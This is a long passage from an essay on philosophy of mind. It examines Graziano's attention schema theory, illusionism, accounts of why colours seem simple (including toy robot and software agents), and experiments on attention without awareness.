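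Chalmers instead defines strong illusionism as the view that there is no phenomenal consciousness, and weak illusionism as the view that there is, but that it lacks some of the features it seems to have. He reports that Graziano and Dennett have tended to prefer the weak kind, but he argues, like Frankish, that only the strong kind can make the hard problem go away. Someone can agree that experience is not private, simple or non-physical and still ask why it is like something to see an apple. Chalmers also counts a view as strong if it allows consciousness only in the sense of some function that the brain performs. Graziano's theory looks strong by that test, because it treats attention, which is a function, as the real thing behind people's talk of experience. Calling experience a "caricature" of attention is therefore unlikely to satisfy someone who was asking about redness.

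Chalmers argues that strong illusionism is false because it implies that nobody feels pain, and people sometimes do. The illusionist answers that her theory predicts that people will find it obvious that they feel pain, so Chalmers's certainty is no evidence against it. Chalmers agrees about the certainty but says that his evidence is the pain itself. He admits that the illusionist has the more interesting side of this exchange, but still thinks the realist is right.

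Neither side seems able to persuade the other. Attention schema theory can't settle the disagreement, because it predicts that people will be equally certain they have experiences whether or not anybody feels anything.

Illusionists do need to explain why their view is so hard to believe. Most people readily accept that the colours they see are not really on the surfaces of things, but far fewer accept that nobody really feels pain. The philosopher François Kammerer, who also works on illusionism, has emphasised this point.

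A reply can be built from an example in Graziano's 2019 paper. A girl crawls about, barks and says "I'm a puppy!" She knows that she isn't, because her body schema, her view of her own hands and her memory of eating breakfast with a spoon all contradict it. If somebody could alter all of these to fit the game, she would sincerely believe that she was a puppy. She might even follow the argument that puppies don't understand English, but her deeper models would go on supporting the belief. Graziano thinks that people who accept his theory are in much the same position. This is a good account of why the belief in experience survives argument, but the depth of the model can't be the whole reason. The visual model of a red apple is just as automatic and as far beyond anyone's control, yet people can give up the belief that redness is on the apple.

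### Mary and the red apple

The philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary is a useful test of both complaints. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Suppose that attention schema theory is true and that she knows it thoroughly. One day somebody hands her a red apple. Most people feel that she then learns what it is like to see red.

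The theory can explain what Mary says when she first holds a red apple. Until then, everything she knew about red was in what Graziano calls higher cognition. Reading about red never caused her visual system to build a model of a red surface, just as telling a child that she is a puppy doesn't alter her body schema. Now her visual system builds such a model for the first time. Her attention schema represents her as mentally grasping it, and she says "So that's what red looks like!", which she could have predicted she would say while still in her room.

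Philosophers disagree about whether Mary has learned a new fact. A realist can say that she has, and that her complete physical knowledge was missing something. An illusionist, Chalmers notes, can say that it only seems to her that she gains new knowledge. The explanation of her words is the same either way, so her words don't favour either view.

But the argument about realism makes it easy to miss that Mary was already aware of things in her room. She saw grey walls, smelled coffee and attended to her books, and she would have told anyone who asked that she was aware of all of it. Her attention schema was working normally. The change when she picks up the apple is in her visual model. An account of the attention schema therefore can't explain what is new for her, even if the only new thing is a belief.

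### What experiences have in common

Graziano agrees that his theory has this limit. He wrote in his 2020 reply that the theory does not address what makes experiences "richly different from each other". It addresses what they share, which is that the person would say each time she is having an experience.

Several commentators asked why Graziano didn't propose something broader. Frankish suggested a schema for the brain's responses, and others suggested schemas for further processes. Graziano welcomed these ideas. He compared himself to someone explaining a car's spark plugs without dismissing the rest of the engine. The brain must also build models of colour, pain, emotion and much else, and these would supply the differences between one experience and another.

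This is a reasonable division of labour, since an account of one part of a system need not explain the others. But it also means that the question mark Mudrik and colleagues gave the theory under content is accurate.

Schurger and Graziano argue that people can introspect on the contents of their consciousness, such as the features of a face, but not on how those contents came to be conscious. Redness is such a content, so the objection concerns something they say people can introspect on, whereas their theory is about how contents come to be conscious.

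### The thought that 2 + 2 = 4

The defence that sensory models supply the differences can be tested on beliefs, which have little or no sensory model. Chalmers points out that beliefs puzzle people much less than sensations do. He calls this the problem of belief and uses it to test a series of proposed solutions to the meta-problem. One is that sensations seem non-physical because introspection doesn't reveal their mechanism, but it doesn't reveal the mechanism of belief either. Another is that sensations seem special because people know about them directly, without inference, but people also know their own beliefs that way.

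The same test can be applied to one of Graziano's own examples, the thought that 2 + 2 = 4, which he lists among the things that attention can take hold of. Suppose the woman in the kitchen looks away from her apple and thinks about this sum. Her attention schema represents her as having hold of the thought, as it did with the apple, and she can truthfully report that she is aware of it. But the thought has no quality like red. People wonder whether someone else might see red where they see green, yet they don't wonder whether someone else's thought that 2 + 2 = 4 feels the way their own thought that 3 + 3 = 6 does.

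Some people say that thinking has a feel of its own, apart from any words or images that come with it. Chalmers replies that such reports are less common and less striking than reports about sensation. Even if these people are right, the feel of a thought is not much like the feel of a colour, and the attention schema treats them alike, so the difference must come from what the woman is attending to.

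This supports Graziano's defence because it places the quality of red in the sensory model, as he does. It also means that his answer to the meta-problem is incomplete. If the attention schema were enough to make people think there is a hard problem, they should find arithmetic about as mysterious as redness.

Graziano could reply that thinking once seemed as mysterious as sensation. In his 2024 article he notes that William James, more than a century ago, included thoughts and decisions in the stream of consciousness along with sensations. He suggests that scholars narrowed their focus to the feel of experience only after computers began to remember and decide things. He may be partly right. Leibniz, whom Schurger and Graziano quote, imagined walking around inside a machine that could "think, feel and have perception", and he seems to have found all three equally baffling. But Graziano gives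 no evidence for his suggestion about scholars' motives. And even if thinking was once as mysterious as seeing, it doesn't follow that a sum ever had a quality like red.

Chalmers considers several ways a theory of this kind could answer the objection. One is that people are most puzzled when the brain represents a simple-seeming relation, awareness, to a simple-seeming quality, such as red, and that beliefs involve no such quality. This is probably Graziano's best option, but it depends on how the brain represents colour, which he has left others to explain.

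### Is attention the right relation?

Chalmers also doubts that attention is what the brain is modelling. He says awareness seems to cover everything a person perceives, whether or not she attends to it, which is why the idea of unconscious perception seems odd at first. He would rather say that consciousness is a model of representation in general. Rosenthal and Gennaro made a related point in their commentaries, that a person can stare at one object and remain aware of another in her peripheral vision.

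Graziano replies that people don't report experiencing everything their brains represent. Their reports closely track attention, and he takes this to show that the model is a model of attention. In the same way, the brain's model of an arm is an arm schema, not a general schema for moving objects, because it tracks the arm. He cites experiments on inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice conspicuous things that they aren't attending to. Attention can also spread away from the point where the eyes are looking, so someone who is aware of the object off to the side is probably giving it at least a little attention.

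Inferring a little attention whenever somebody reports awareness is risky, because awareness will then go with attention no matter what happens. Testing the claim requires a measure of attention that doesn't rely on the report. The rest of the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since Graziano is talking about what the model tracks and Chalmers about how awareness seems. A model could track attention and still depict it, inaccurately, as a general openness to whatever is there. It makes little difference for colour who is right, because the woman stands in the same relation to a red apple as to a green one, whether that relation is attention or representation.

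### Does the theory answer the whole meta-problem?

Some readers think Graziano has left nothing out. In *Book review*, on *Rethinking Consciousness*, Byrnes (2020) imagines a conversation between a normal person and a man who has solved the meta-problem. She asks about qualia, and he explains why a brain would ask about qualia. When she protests that he isn't answering her questions, he explains why a brain would say that. Byrnes sides with the man but finds the result "annoying and deeply unsatisfying".

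In the comments under the review, he says he doesn't believe that a being without consciousness could have exactly the same thoughts as a conscious one and write the same books about consciousness. He infers that a complete explanation of the books must also explain consciousness, just as a complete explanation of why he says he is wearing a watch would have to mention the watch. He believes attention schema theory answers every part of the meta-problem that he can think of, and concludes that there is nothing more to consciousness than the theory describes.

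A commenter replies that if consciousness causes people's reports of it, then it exists and needs its own explanation, separate from that of the reports. Either side can use the watch to support its case. It suggests that no complete explanation of the reports will leave consciousness out, but it doesn't show whether Graziano's explanation is complete.

That is the weakest step in Byrnes's argument. He discusses five things people say about consciousness, including that it isn't physical and that nobody else has access to it, but none of the five is about a particular quality. His explanation of why people say consciousness isn't physical does improve on the bare claim that the schema leaves out physical detail. He says a person's model of attention has no colour or texture, just as her model of multiplication has no saltiness.

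Graziano had used a similar comparison in 2019 to answer Kammerer, who asked why people don't simply regard the physical features of consciousness as unknown. When someone taps you on the shoulder, you don't think the touch has a taste you haven't discovered. Taste is irrelevant to it, and Graziano thinks weight and hardness are irrelevant to awareness in the same way. This plausibly explains why awareness seems non-physical. But weight and hardness are just as irrelevant to the belief that Canberra is in Australia, so this account also faces the problem of belief.

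Since 2020, Byrnes has developed his views in a series of posts about people's intuitive models of themselves. A commenter on one post, *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, objects that his account covers only the coarse workings of awareness. People might have had the same stream of reportable contents without claiming to be conscious, or might have claimed it in a very different way. If so, describing the stream doesn't explain the claims. This objection is weaker against Graziano, who proposes a separate source for the claims. But one can make the same objection about colour, because people might have had the same attention schema and found red no more remarkable than a sum in arithmetic.

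Other critics argue that if a quality is nothing more than some function of the brain, we should be able to work out which quality it is from a description of the brain. A table of known pairings wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't cover a colour that nobody has yet seen. Attention schema theory can't make this prediction, because the schema is the same for every colour. A good theory of the visual model might partly succeed, by letting Mary work out before she leaves her room that red will look more like orange than like green. But if somebody then handed her a red card and a green card without saying which was which, this wouldn't help her tell them apart until she had seen something she knew to be orange.

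## Why a colour would seem simple and indescribable

Since the attention schema is the same for every colour, it can't explain why red seems simple, or why the woman in the kitchen can say so little about it. Some philosophers and programmers have tried to derive both facts from the way a brain or a machine represents colour. Their proposals require only that whatever describes red has very little information about it, so red itself need not be simple.

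### Qualities that nothing needs to have

Chalmers also asks why colours seem to be special qualities of surfaces, over and above anything physical, which is a meta-problem for colour. He starts from the idea that colour vision is useful for marking surfaces as alike or different. The visual system can't sort surfaces by their pigments because it has no information about them. It could record how much every surface differs from every other, but he thinks this would be inefficient. For a hundred surfaces it would have to record 4,950 differences, whereas describing each surface with three numbers would take only 300 numbers. He suggests that evolution found a more efficient solution, in which the visual system represents each surface as having an intrinsic quality and gives the same quality to surfaces that affect it in the same way.

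He calls this primitive quality attribution, where "primitive" means not made up of anything simpler. The scheme is useful even if no surface has such a quality. The philosopher Richard Hall describes experienced colours as "dummy properties", which vision introduces to make its work easier. The quality may even be one that nothing could have. A person can search for a spring that restores youth although no such spring exists, and the visual system can likewise represent the apple as having a simple quality that does not exist.

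Colours would seem irreducible because of how the visual system encodes them. If it records colour on separate axes, such as reddish to greenish, and records position and size separately, then nothing in its record of an apple's colour connects that colour to the apple's physical properties.

Introspection might work the same way. The brain needs to keep track of which of its own states are alike, but it has no access to the neurons involved, so it might represent those states as having simple qualities. The philosopher Derk Pereboom's "qualitative inaccuracy" thesis is roughly that people misrepresent their experiences as having primitive qualities that the experiences lack. If this is right, the woman makes the same kind of mistake about her experience of the apple as she makes about the apple itself.

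Chalmers points out that this works best if an experience of red seems to contain a red quality separate from the redness of the apple. Many philosophers now deny that experience even seems this way. When the woman tries to examine her experience of red, she finds the redness of the apple. Byrne's *Color and the Mind-Body Problem* describes a view on which experiences inherit their qualitative character from the colours they represent, so that a satisfying explanation of the colours would leave nothing mysterious in the experience. If so, one set of simple qualities is enough, and it is unclear why introspection would add a second.

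### A simple relation to a simple quality

Chalmers therefore prefers to add a relation. A robot in front of a red square is connected to it by a long causal process, from the light that reaches its camera to the effects on its behaviour, but the robot seldom needs those details. Its model of itself can contain a single unanalysed relation, "seeing", between the robot and the square. He calls this primitive relation attribution and thinks people do something similar. Their perceptual models represent things as having simple qualities, and their introspective models represent them as having a simple relation, awareness, to those qualities. It seems to the woman that she has a simple awareness of a simple red, although the physical facts behind both are complicated.

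The attention schema could supply only the awareness. Suppose her attention schema works normally, but her visual model gives her speech system a full account of the light reflected by the apple. She would still say she was aware of the apple's colour, and she might still find her awareness mysterious, but she could describe the colour at length. Now suppose her visual model is normal, but her attention schema contains a detailed account of how signals compete in the cortex. She could explain what her awareness consists of, but red would be as hard to describe as ever. The combined explanation needs both a simplified model of attention and a simplified model of colour, and Graziano has proposed a mechanism for the first.

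### Symbols that a program can only compare

The computer scientist Gary Drescher offers a model of the other simplification in his book *Good and Real* (2006). A program written in the language Lisp can create a new symbol, called a gensym (for "generated symbol"), that is used only to label something. The program can check whether two gensyms are the same, but it can't learn anything else from them, because a gensym's name has no meaning and another copy of the program may use a different name for the same purpose. Cloakroom tickets work in much the same way, since the number on a ticket identifies a coat without describing it.

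Drescher proposes that qualia are like gensyms. A person can tell red from green and recognise red when she sees it again, but she can't say what is reddish about red. Asking whether her red is the same as someone else's would be like asking whether ticket 14 in one theatre means the same as ticket 14 in another. In *Hard-problem agent*, Tomasik (2014) turned the idea into a short program that converts a wavelength into a "neural pattern", converts the pattern into a colour word, and reports the word.

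A plain gensym is too crude for colour, however, because two gensyms can only be the same or different, not more or less alike. People find red more like orange than like green, so their colour labels must have some internal structure that affects their judgements of similarity even though they can't report it.

### A robot that stores three numbers

Suppose a robot stores the colour of each surface as three numbers, which stand for how reddish or greenish, how yellowish or bluish, and how light it is. A separate component calculates the distance between two surfaces:

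d = √((a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)² + (c₁ − c₂)²)

The speech system receives these distances but never the numbers themselves.

| Surface | Stored numbers | Distance from the apple | What the robot can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second apple | 60, 20, 40 | 0 | The same colour |
| Tomato | 60, 26, 48 | 10 | Different, but very similar |
| Orange | 40, 60, 80 | 60 | Less similar |
| Leaf | −40, 20, 40 | 100 | Least similar |

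If someone asks the robot what the apple's red is like, it can answer that the red is close to the tomato's colour, further from the orange's and further still from the leaf's. If she asks it to describe the red alone, it has nothing to add, because its speech system only has information about how the colours of pairs of surfaces compare. If she asks whether red has parts, it finds none, although there are three numbers in the store. If she asks how it knows that the apple is red, it may say that it is seeing red, but it can't give a further reason when she asks how it knows that. Chalmers makes this last point about a computer that detects a green object.

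The robot also has no information about why it can't say more. An engineer could explain its design to the robot, but this would not change what reaches its speech system when it looks at the apple. *The Glasses on Your Face*, an essay on an internet forum, makes the same point with a program that gives every file a hidden "nifty" score and can report only which of two files scores higher. Even if the program could read its own code, files would still seem more or less nifty to it, without any explanation.

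With enough distances, the robot could discover that its colours vary in three dimensions, much as people have found that colours vary in hue, saturation and lightness. It still couldn't recover the numbers, because reversing the sign of the first number for every surface leaves every distance the same. A second robot with those signs reversed would store −60 for the apple, on the side where the first robot stores greens, and would answer every question the same way.

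To most people, orange looks both reddish and yellowish, while pure red doesn't look like a mixture. The robot can work out that orange lies between red and yellow, but by the same test red lies between orange and purple, so distances alone give it no reason to treat red as purer than orange. Limited access explains why the robot can't describe any of its colours, but it doesn't explain why people find some colours simpler than others.

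### The program by Muehlhauser and Shlegeris

*A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes a real program with a similar design. Muehlhauser chose some philosophical proposals, and Buck Shlegeris wrote code to implement them. Their agent "experiences" a colour when someone gives it a number from 0 to 255. The numbers form a wheel, so 255 is next to 0. The number 20 stands for red, and 21 for something very close to red. The agent stores the colours in the order it receives them.

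To answer a question, the agent passes everything it knows, as logical axioms, to Z3, a theorem prover that works out what follows from a set of statements. It gives Z3 the differences between colours but not the colours' numbers. The agent can therefore say whether the first colour it saw was the same as the sixth, and whether the first was more like the second or the third. When asked whether the fourth colour was 20, it replies that it doesn't know.

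Shlegeris's *A software agent illustrating some features of an illusionist account of consciousness* includes a sample run in which the program answers philosophical questions. When asked whether two agents called Bob and Jane have the same qualia for every colour, the program answers that they might or might not. It also answers that an agent can have an illusion of red, and that it could itself be under the illusion that Buck is experiencing a colour. But it answers that Buck cannot have the illusion that he himself is experiencing redness.

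The answer about Bob and Jane is less impressive than it looks, because Z3 returns "Both are possible" whenever the axioms don't determine the answer. The agent's "I don't know" about the number 20 translates the same result. If the program had a term for bicycles and no axioms about who owns one, it would give the same answer about whether Bob has a bicycle. It lacks information about other agents' colours, but nothing in it corresponds to finding this puzzling.

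In his appendix to the report, Shlegeris explains why the logic they used can't come closer to a human reaction. People typically assume that everyone sees colours as they do, until someone tells them about the inverted spectrum and they realise that nothing they believe rules it out. Ordinary first-order logic can't express a belief that someone holds by default and then gives up. Shlegeris also couldn't directly express a step that the philosopher David Armstrong thought people take, from not perceiving that something has a feature to perceiving that it lacks the feature. The robot would need that step to get from finding no parts in red to being convinced that red has none, and Graziano needs something like it to explain why awareness seems non-physical.

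Muehlhauser doesn't think the program is a compelling answer to critics who say that illusionists have left out the details, or that it is close to being something whose welfare matters morally. He had hoped that a series of more elaborate agents would eventually make it hard for researchers to name a missing feature of human consciousness. After this attempt he judged that even five mechanisms would be too few, and that an adequate explanation of ten would be too long for many people to read. He had also guessed that coding a proposal would reveal something interesting about it, such as a hidden incoherence, in about a fifth of cases. He lowered that estimate, and the two of them stopped.

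### Does limited access explain redness?

These proposals are best at explaining why colour seems simple. Any system that reports on its own states will reach a point where it has no more information to report, and colour is plausibly such a point. The proposals also allow for similarity between colours, provided that the labels have structure. But they don't explain why red seems like red and not like green. The two robots with opposite signs give the same answers for the same reasons, so the explanation of their answers includes nothing specific to red.

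The objection that a theory explains only reports of experience applies here too. Astral Codex Ten's *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* raises it using a p-zombie, an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no experience. The zombie's brain encodes red as a basic concept that the zombie can't break down. But the blogger finds it hard to say what the zombie is missing, since its encoding matches the experience perfectly.

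Dennett would reply that nothing is missing. In a passage that Clark (2019) quotes in *Locating Consciousness*, he attributes the apparent simplicity of qualia to the limited resolution of the brain's "discernment machinery", and says that they are in fact highly structured properties of neural representations. Clark is willing to accept this kind of explanation but denies that it exposes an illusion. He argues that a person who sees red can make out no further components in it, which he calls the hallmark of a quality, and that whatever appears qualitative in experience counts as qualitative.

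The robot is a difficulty for this argument. It can't find any components in red either, so if that were enough for a quality, the robot would have one. Clark could fairly answer that he is talking about how things appear in experience, and that the robot may have no experience. But then the absence of discernible parts isn't what distinguishes the woman from the robot.

The proposals must also explain why people believe that red is *something*, when the robot might just report that it has run out of information. Muehlhauser quotes Tomasik's summary of an idea from Loosemore (2012) that would help. Thinking about what a chair is leads to other concepts, such as legs, a seat and sitting. The concept of red is connected directly to the senses and leads to no simpler concepts, but the machinery that analyses concepts still returns the answer that red is some extra, basic property of experience.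 This explains both why people believe red is something and why they can't describe it, but it would work equally well for green.

### Why experiences are harder to give up than colours

If the brain attributes simple qualities to apples and to experiences for similar reasons, people should find it about equally easy to accept that apples lack these qualities and that experiences do. But as Kammerer has stressed, people find this much harder to accept about experiences. Chalmers calls the task of explaining this difference the resistance problem.

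Kammerer's own solution is that people have an innate theory of what an illusion is, and that this theory makes an illusion of experience seem impossible.

1. To have an illusion of something is to be affected just as if one were correctly perceiving it, although it isn't there.
2. To be affected just as if one were correctly perceiving one's own experience of red, one must have an experience of red.
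3. So in an illusion of having that experience, the experience would be both present and absent.

Muehlhauser and Shlegeris built this reasoning into their agent, which explains the pattern in its answers. Buck's experience can be absent while the agent has an illusion of it, because the illusion affects the agent and not Buck. The contradiction appears when Buck is the one under the illusion. Kammerer thinks this shows why people would find illusionism incoherent even if it were true, not that illusionism is false.

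Chalmers agrees that some people object to illusionism in this way. But they are just as reluctant to accept the statement that nobody has conscious experiences, which doesn't mention illusions, so their resistance must have a deeper source.

The woman may find it easy to give up the redness of the apple partly because she can still attribute redness to her experience. Chalmers finds in Dennett the idea that when people learn there is no red stripe in front of them, they conclude that there must be one in the mind. If she also gives up the redness of her experience, she has nothing left to attribute it to. This explains why she gives up the apple's redness easily, but not why she insists on attributing redness to something.

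The simple relation in the combined picture may help explain the resistance. Chalmers suggests that awareness seems to acquaint people directly with the qualities they perceive. The woman knows that bad light or tinted glasses, for example, could make her wrong about an apple, because her understanding of vision includes steps that can fail. If her model of her own awareness contains no steps, it gives her no similar way to understand how awareness could fail. The attention schema would then contribute to the resistance by leaving out mechanism, though this is only a conjecture.

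Some philosophers doubt that colour is a good model for experience. On the standard view, colour and consciousness pose the same kind of problem, because there is reason to identify each with familiar natural phenomena but it is hard to see how the identity could hold. Sundström (2007), in *Colour and consciousness*, accepts this for colour but rejects it for consciousness, which he thinks philosophers have made out to be more "colour-like" than they have reason to. If he is right, the resistance is less surprising, and an account of why surfaces seem to have simple qualities may tell us little about experiences.

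### A challenge about the colour green

The forum writer Mitchell Porter takes the opposite approach in *State your physical account of experienced color*. He asks readers to look at a green word at the top of the page, then imagine the neurons they believe are responsible for the green they see, down to the colourless atoms. He then asks which aspect of those moving atoms is actually green. He sees three options: deny that anything is green, accept that experience isn't physical, or revise our account of what physical things are.

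One reader replies that the neurons with which people think about antiprotons aren't antiprotons either. A representation of green doesn't have to be green, so searching the brain for something green will fail. On the dummy-property view, nothing outside the brain has to be green in that way either. This is the first of Porter's options. He would say that it denies the obvious, since there is green in front of anyone who looks, and that limited access doesn't explain that away.

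*The Glasses on Your Face* questions why redness should be so central to the debate. The essay argues that explaining why red looks the way it does is a separate problem from explaining why anyone is conscious of anything, because redness is only one of the many things a mind can represent. It says that people can understand what it is for a statement to be true without first settling every question in quantum physics, and that an account of consciousness likewise needn't cover everything a mind can represent. Graziano also separates the two problems, which again leaves the question about red to a different theory.

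The essay also raises the question of why nobody puzzles as much over the "shape of shapes". A reader of Porter's post raises a similar question and is told that programmers know how to give a computer an internal model of a shape, but nobody knows how to write a function called "seeRed()". The robot example suggests a less mysterious difference. If the robot stores the apple's outline as a list of points that its speech system can read, it can describe the shape point by point, whereas for colour it has only the distances.

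Chalmers proposed something similar for people in 1990, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He observed that experience seems stranger the more the brain has collapsed distinctions and recoded the original information. Vision preserves shape very well, and shape doesn't seem especially strange. He finds colour and taste, which go through much more recoding, "strange indeed".

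## Tests of whether brains and artificial agents use a model of attention

Unless brains contain an attention schema, it can't help explain why awareness seems simple. Graziano's main testable prediction comes from his comparison with the body schema. When the brain's model of an arm is missing or wrong, the arm can still move, but it wobbles, is slow to leave a position that is no longer useful, and is more easily disturbed by a push. Likewise, if a person attends to something without being aware of it because her attention schema has failed to register that attention, she should control the attention badly. It should be unsteady, hard to withdraw, and too dependent on outside influences such as the thing's brightness.

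Attention schema theory allows something a person sees to hold less of her attention than something she doesn't see, because controlling attention well sometimes means reducing it. If awareness were just a high degree of attention, as many people would expect, something she sees should always hold more.

### Attended but unseen colours

The prediction can be tested only if people sometimes attend to things without being aware of them. The first good evidence that they do came from GY, a patient with blindsight. Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood (2008), in *Attended but unseen*, then looked for attention without awareness in four people with normal vision, using colours.

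On the key trials, an arrow pointed up or down, and then two small discs flashed on the screen, one above the centre and one below. One disc was very pale red and the other very pale green. A fraction of a second later, a ring appeared around where each disc had been. The ring hides the disc from awareness, an effect called metacontrast masking. Both rings were the same colour, and the participant pressed a button to report it. The arrow did not help with this, but participants had a reason to follow it because on most other trials only one ring appeared, and the arrow usually pointed to it.

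A hidden red disc speeds up the response to a red ring and slows the response to a green one. All four participants answered faster when the arrow pointed to the disc that matched the rings than when it pointed to the other disc. Since the two rings were identical, the arrow could only have had this effect by changing how the brain processed the discs.

None of the participants mentioned the discs afterwards, even when asked directly, and they were astonished to see the discs in a slowed-down replay. They might have glimpsed the discs and forgotten them, so the researchers ran a second experiment. Participants watched two sequences and said which one contained discs. Each of the four participants did this 1,400 times, and all performed at chance.

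So the brain can register a colour, boost it through attention and let it affect a button press without the person reporting any colour. This fits Rosenthal's view that sensory quality can exist without consciousness, but the experiment doesn't require anything as rich as a quality, because the brain only had to register whether the disc's colour matched the ring's. Drescher's gensyms, which a program can compare but not describe, would have been enough for that.

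Four people is a small sample, although each completed thousands of trials. Other methods give some support. Bahrami, Lavie and Rees (2007), in *Attentional Load Modulates Responses of Human Primary Visual Cortex to Invisible Stimuli*, scanned people who were doing an easy or a demanding task at the centre of their vision while invisible images appeared further out. The demands of the task changed how the primary visual cortex responded to those images. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* describes a late electrical response in the brain, the P3b, to colours that participants did not report seeing, but only when the colours mattered for the task. The researchers had not expected this response, though, and they found nothing similar for shapes. Kentridge and colleagues discuss a conflicting result from Kanai, Tsuchiya and Verstraten, who hid images by showing a rapidly changing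 pattern to the other eye. They found that attending to a feature affected the processing of the hidden images but that attending to a place did not.

The philosopher Christopher Mole defends the common-sense view that people are conscious of everything they attend to. In *Attention and Consciousness*, he argues that earlier claims by Kentridge and Heywood fail to overturn it. A defender of this view could say that participants in the coloured-disc experiment attended to a place on the screen, which they could see, and that the disc benefited only from being in that place. *Attention to Unseen Objects* (2013) likewise describes GY as attending to locations in the blind part of his visual field. This is a reasonable objection to an experiment in which a visible arrow directs attention. It is less of a problem when the unseen thing itself draws attention, as it does in most tests of the attention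 schema.

### Unsteady attention

One of the results that best fits the theory was published before the theory was proposed. In *Greater disruption due to failure of inhibitory control on an ambiguous distractor* (2006), Tsushima and colleagues reported that irrelevant movement on a screen disturbed people's performance more when it was too weak for them to notice than when they could see it. Brain scans showed more activity in the visual cortex and less in the lateral prefrontal cortex for the unnoticed movement.

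This is hard to explain if awareness is just a high degree of attention. Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020), in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*, argue that some attention goes to the movement, but the brain's model of attention doesn't include this, so the brain doesn't correct it. The title of the 2006 paper suggests an explanation that doesn't need such a model. Perhaps the prefrontal cortex suppresses distractors only when their signals are strong enough to trigger it.

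Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, designed three experiments to test the theory directly. In the first, a white spot appeared to the left or right of centre for about a twentieth of a second. A white ring then appeared on each side and masked the spot. If the rings came immediately, participants usually missed the spot, and if they came a twentieth of a second later, participants usually saw it. Next, a slightly tilted line appeared on one of the rings, and participants reported its tilt as fast as they could. The spot gave no clue to where the line would be, but people respond faster to something that appears where they are already attending. The researchers could therefore measure how much attention the spot had drawn:

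attention to the spot = average response time when the line was on the other side − average response time when it was on the same side

They took this measure at five delays, from about 165 to 590 milliseconds after the spot appeared, with 15 people at each delay. Participants said they had seen the spot on 80% of the trials with late rings and 30% of those with early rings. Averaged over all the delays, the spot drew about the same amount of attention in both conditions. Attention stayed fairly constant across delays when people could usually see the spot, but varied a great deal when they usually couldn't. At 270 milliseconds, it was greater when they usually couldn't see the spot. This pattern would not occur if awareness simply increased attention.

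In the second experiment, the researchers tested 75 new people and stopped asking whether they had seen the spot, which made the spot irrelevant. People normally attend briefly to an irrelevant flash and then avoid its location for a moment, an effect called inhibition of return. The visible spot produced this effect at 485 milliseconds, but attention to the hidden spot faded to nothing. Across the two experiments, people kept attending to the visible spot when it mattered and turned away when it didn't, whereas their attention to the hidden spot followed much the same time course in both cases.

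The third experiment used a single dark pixel so faint that the same person saw it on some trials and missed it on others. The researchers measured attention 50 milliseconds after the pixel appeared and compared a fainter pixel with a darker one. Among 26 people, the pixel's contrast affected attention more when they were sure they had seen nothing than when they were sure they had seen it.

All three predictions held, but the evidence is fairly weak. The key statistical tests gave p-values of .02 or .03, not far below the conventional limit of .05. Each person in the first two experiments was tested at only one delay, because testing all five would have taken about seven and a half hours per person. The "wobble" is therefore a difference between groups, not a change observed within one person. At each delay, the same people completed both the visible and the hidden trials, so differences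 between the groups can't easily explain why only the hidden trials varied. But the early and late rings were also physically different displays, and their timing might affect attention directly.

The third result is also disputed. Baier, Goller and Ansorge (2020), in *Awareness and Stimulus-Driven Spatial Attention as Independent Processes*, varied how visible a target was and, separately, whether its colour made it stand out from its surroundings. They regard awareness and this automatic kind of attention as independent. If this is true in general, awareness should not have changed the effect of contrast in the experiment with the pixel.

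Webb and colleagues consider another explanation, that people who are aware of something can simply decide how much to attend to it. They reply that inhibition of return is usually automatic and that 50 milliseconds is too short for a decision. This seems right, but a better alternative doesn't involve decisions. Perhaps a signal that becomes strong enough reaches many systems at once, including those that control attention and those that produce reports. Awareness and good control of attention would then occur together because they have a common cause, as global workspace theory might lead us to expect, and the brain wouldn't need a model of attention. Webb and colleagues say that their results don't prove attention schema theory, but show that it passed a test it could have failed.

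### A rule that people follow without knowing it

Wilterson and colleagues tested a more complicated prediction. In their main task, a ring flashed at one of ten places on the screen, and an array of black rings followed. Half a second after the first ring appeared, a slanted line appeared in the same place or one position to the left or right, and participants reported its slant. For each participant, the line was on one particular side of the first ring 70% of the time.

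In this task, if people respond faster when the line appears exactly where the ring was, the ring has drawn their attention. If they respond faster when the line appears on the likelier side, their brains have learned the rule and shifted attention to that side.

Attention schema theory implies that people can use the rule without being aware of it, whereas common sense suggests that they would need to know it. According to the theory, the brain needs a model of attention only when it has to adjust that attention. It has to adjust the attention that the ring has drawn, so people must be aware of the ring, but it doesn't have to adjust any attention to the rule. People also shouldn't need to be aware of anything for the ring to draw their attention in the first place.

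In the first two experiments the ring was red and easy to see, and in the third it was black, which made it invisible among the black rings that followed.

| Experiment | Participants' awareness | People | Pull towards the ring | Shift to the likelier side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saw the ring and knew the rule | 28 | 7.3 ms | 8.9 ms |
| 2 | Saw the ring but didn't know the rule | 25 | 13.8 ms | 10.4 ms |
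| 3 | Didn't see the ring or know the rule | 27 | 7.4 ms | 3.8 ms |

Every effect in the table is statistically significant except the last, the 3.8-millisecond shift. The second experiment is the more impressive, because people followed a rule that none of them could state afterwards. It also rules out the obvious explanation for the third experiment's result, that people failed to shift their attention because they didn't know there was a rule.

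However, an effect that is significant in one experiment and not in another may still be about the same size in both. The shift was 6.7 milliseconds smaller in the third experiment than in the second, with an uncertainty of about 5.2 milliseconds based on the published standard errors, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The colour of the ring is a further complication, because a red ring stands out among black ones, and this might help the brain learn the rule whether or not the person is aware of the ring.

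A fourth experiment addressed the first of these problems by testing 36 people with the invisible ring on 600 trials each, three times as many as before. They showed no clear shift in the first 500 trials, which is better evidence of impairment than the third experiment provides. But in the last 100 trials they shifted by 10.7 milliseconds, about as much as people who could see the ring. Wilterson and colleagues suggest that the brain may have two ways of learning, a fast one that uses a model of attention and a slow one that doesn't. They call this speculation. It is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender could attribute any control of attention without awareness to the slow one.

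In the fifth experiment, people who could see the ring shifted their attention even on trials when an eye tracker confirmed that their eyes had stayed still. In the sixth, a shift learned at some places on the screen carried over to neighbouring places where participants had not practised. This carry-over is only weak evidence that the brain learns a general model of attention, because learned habits also often spread to similar situations.

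### The temporoparietal junction

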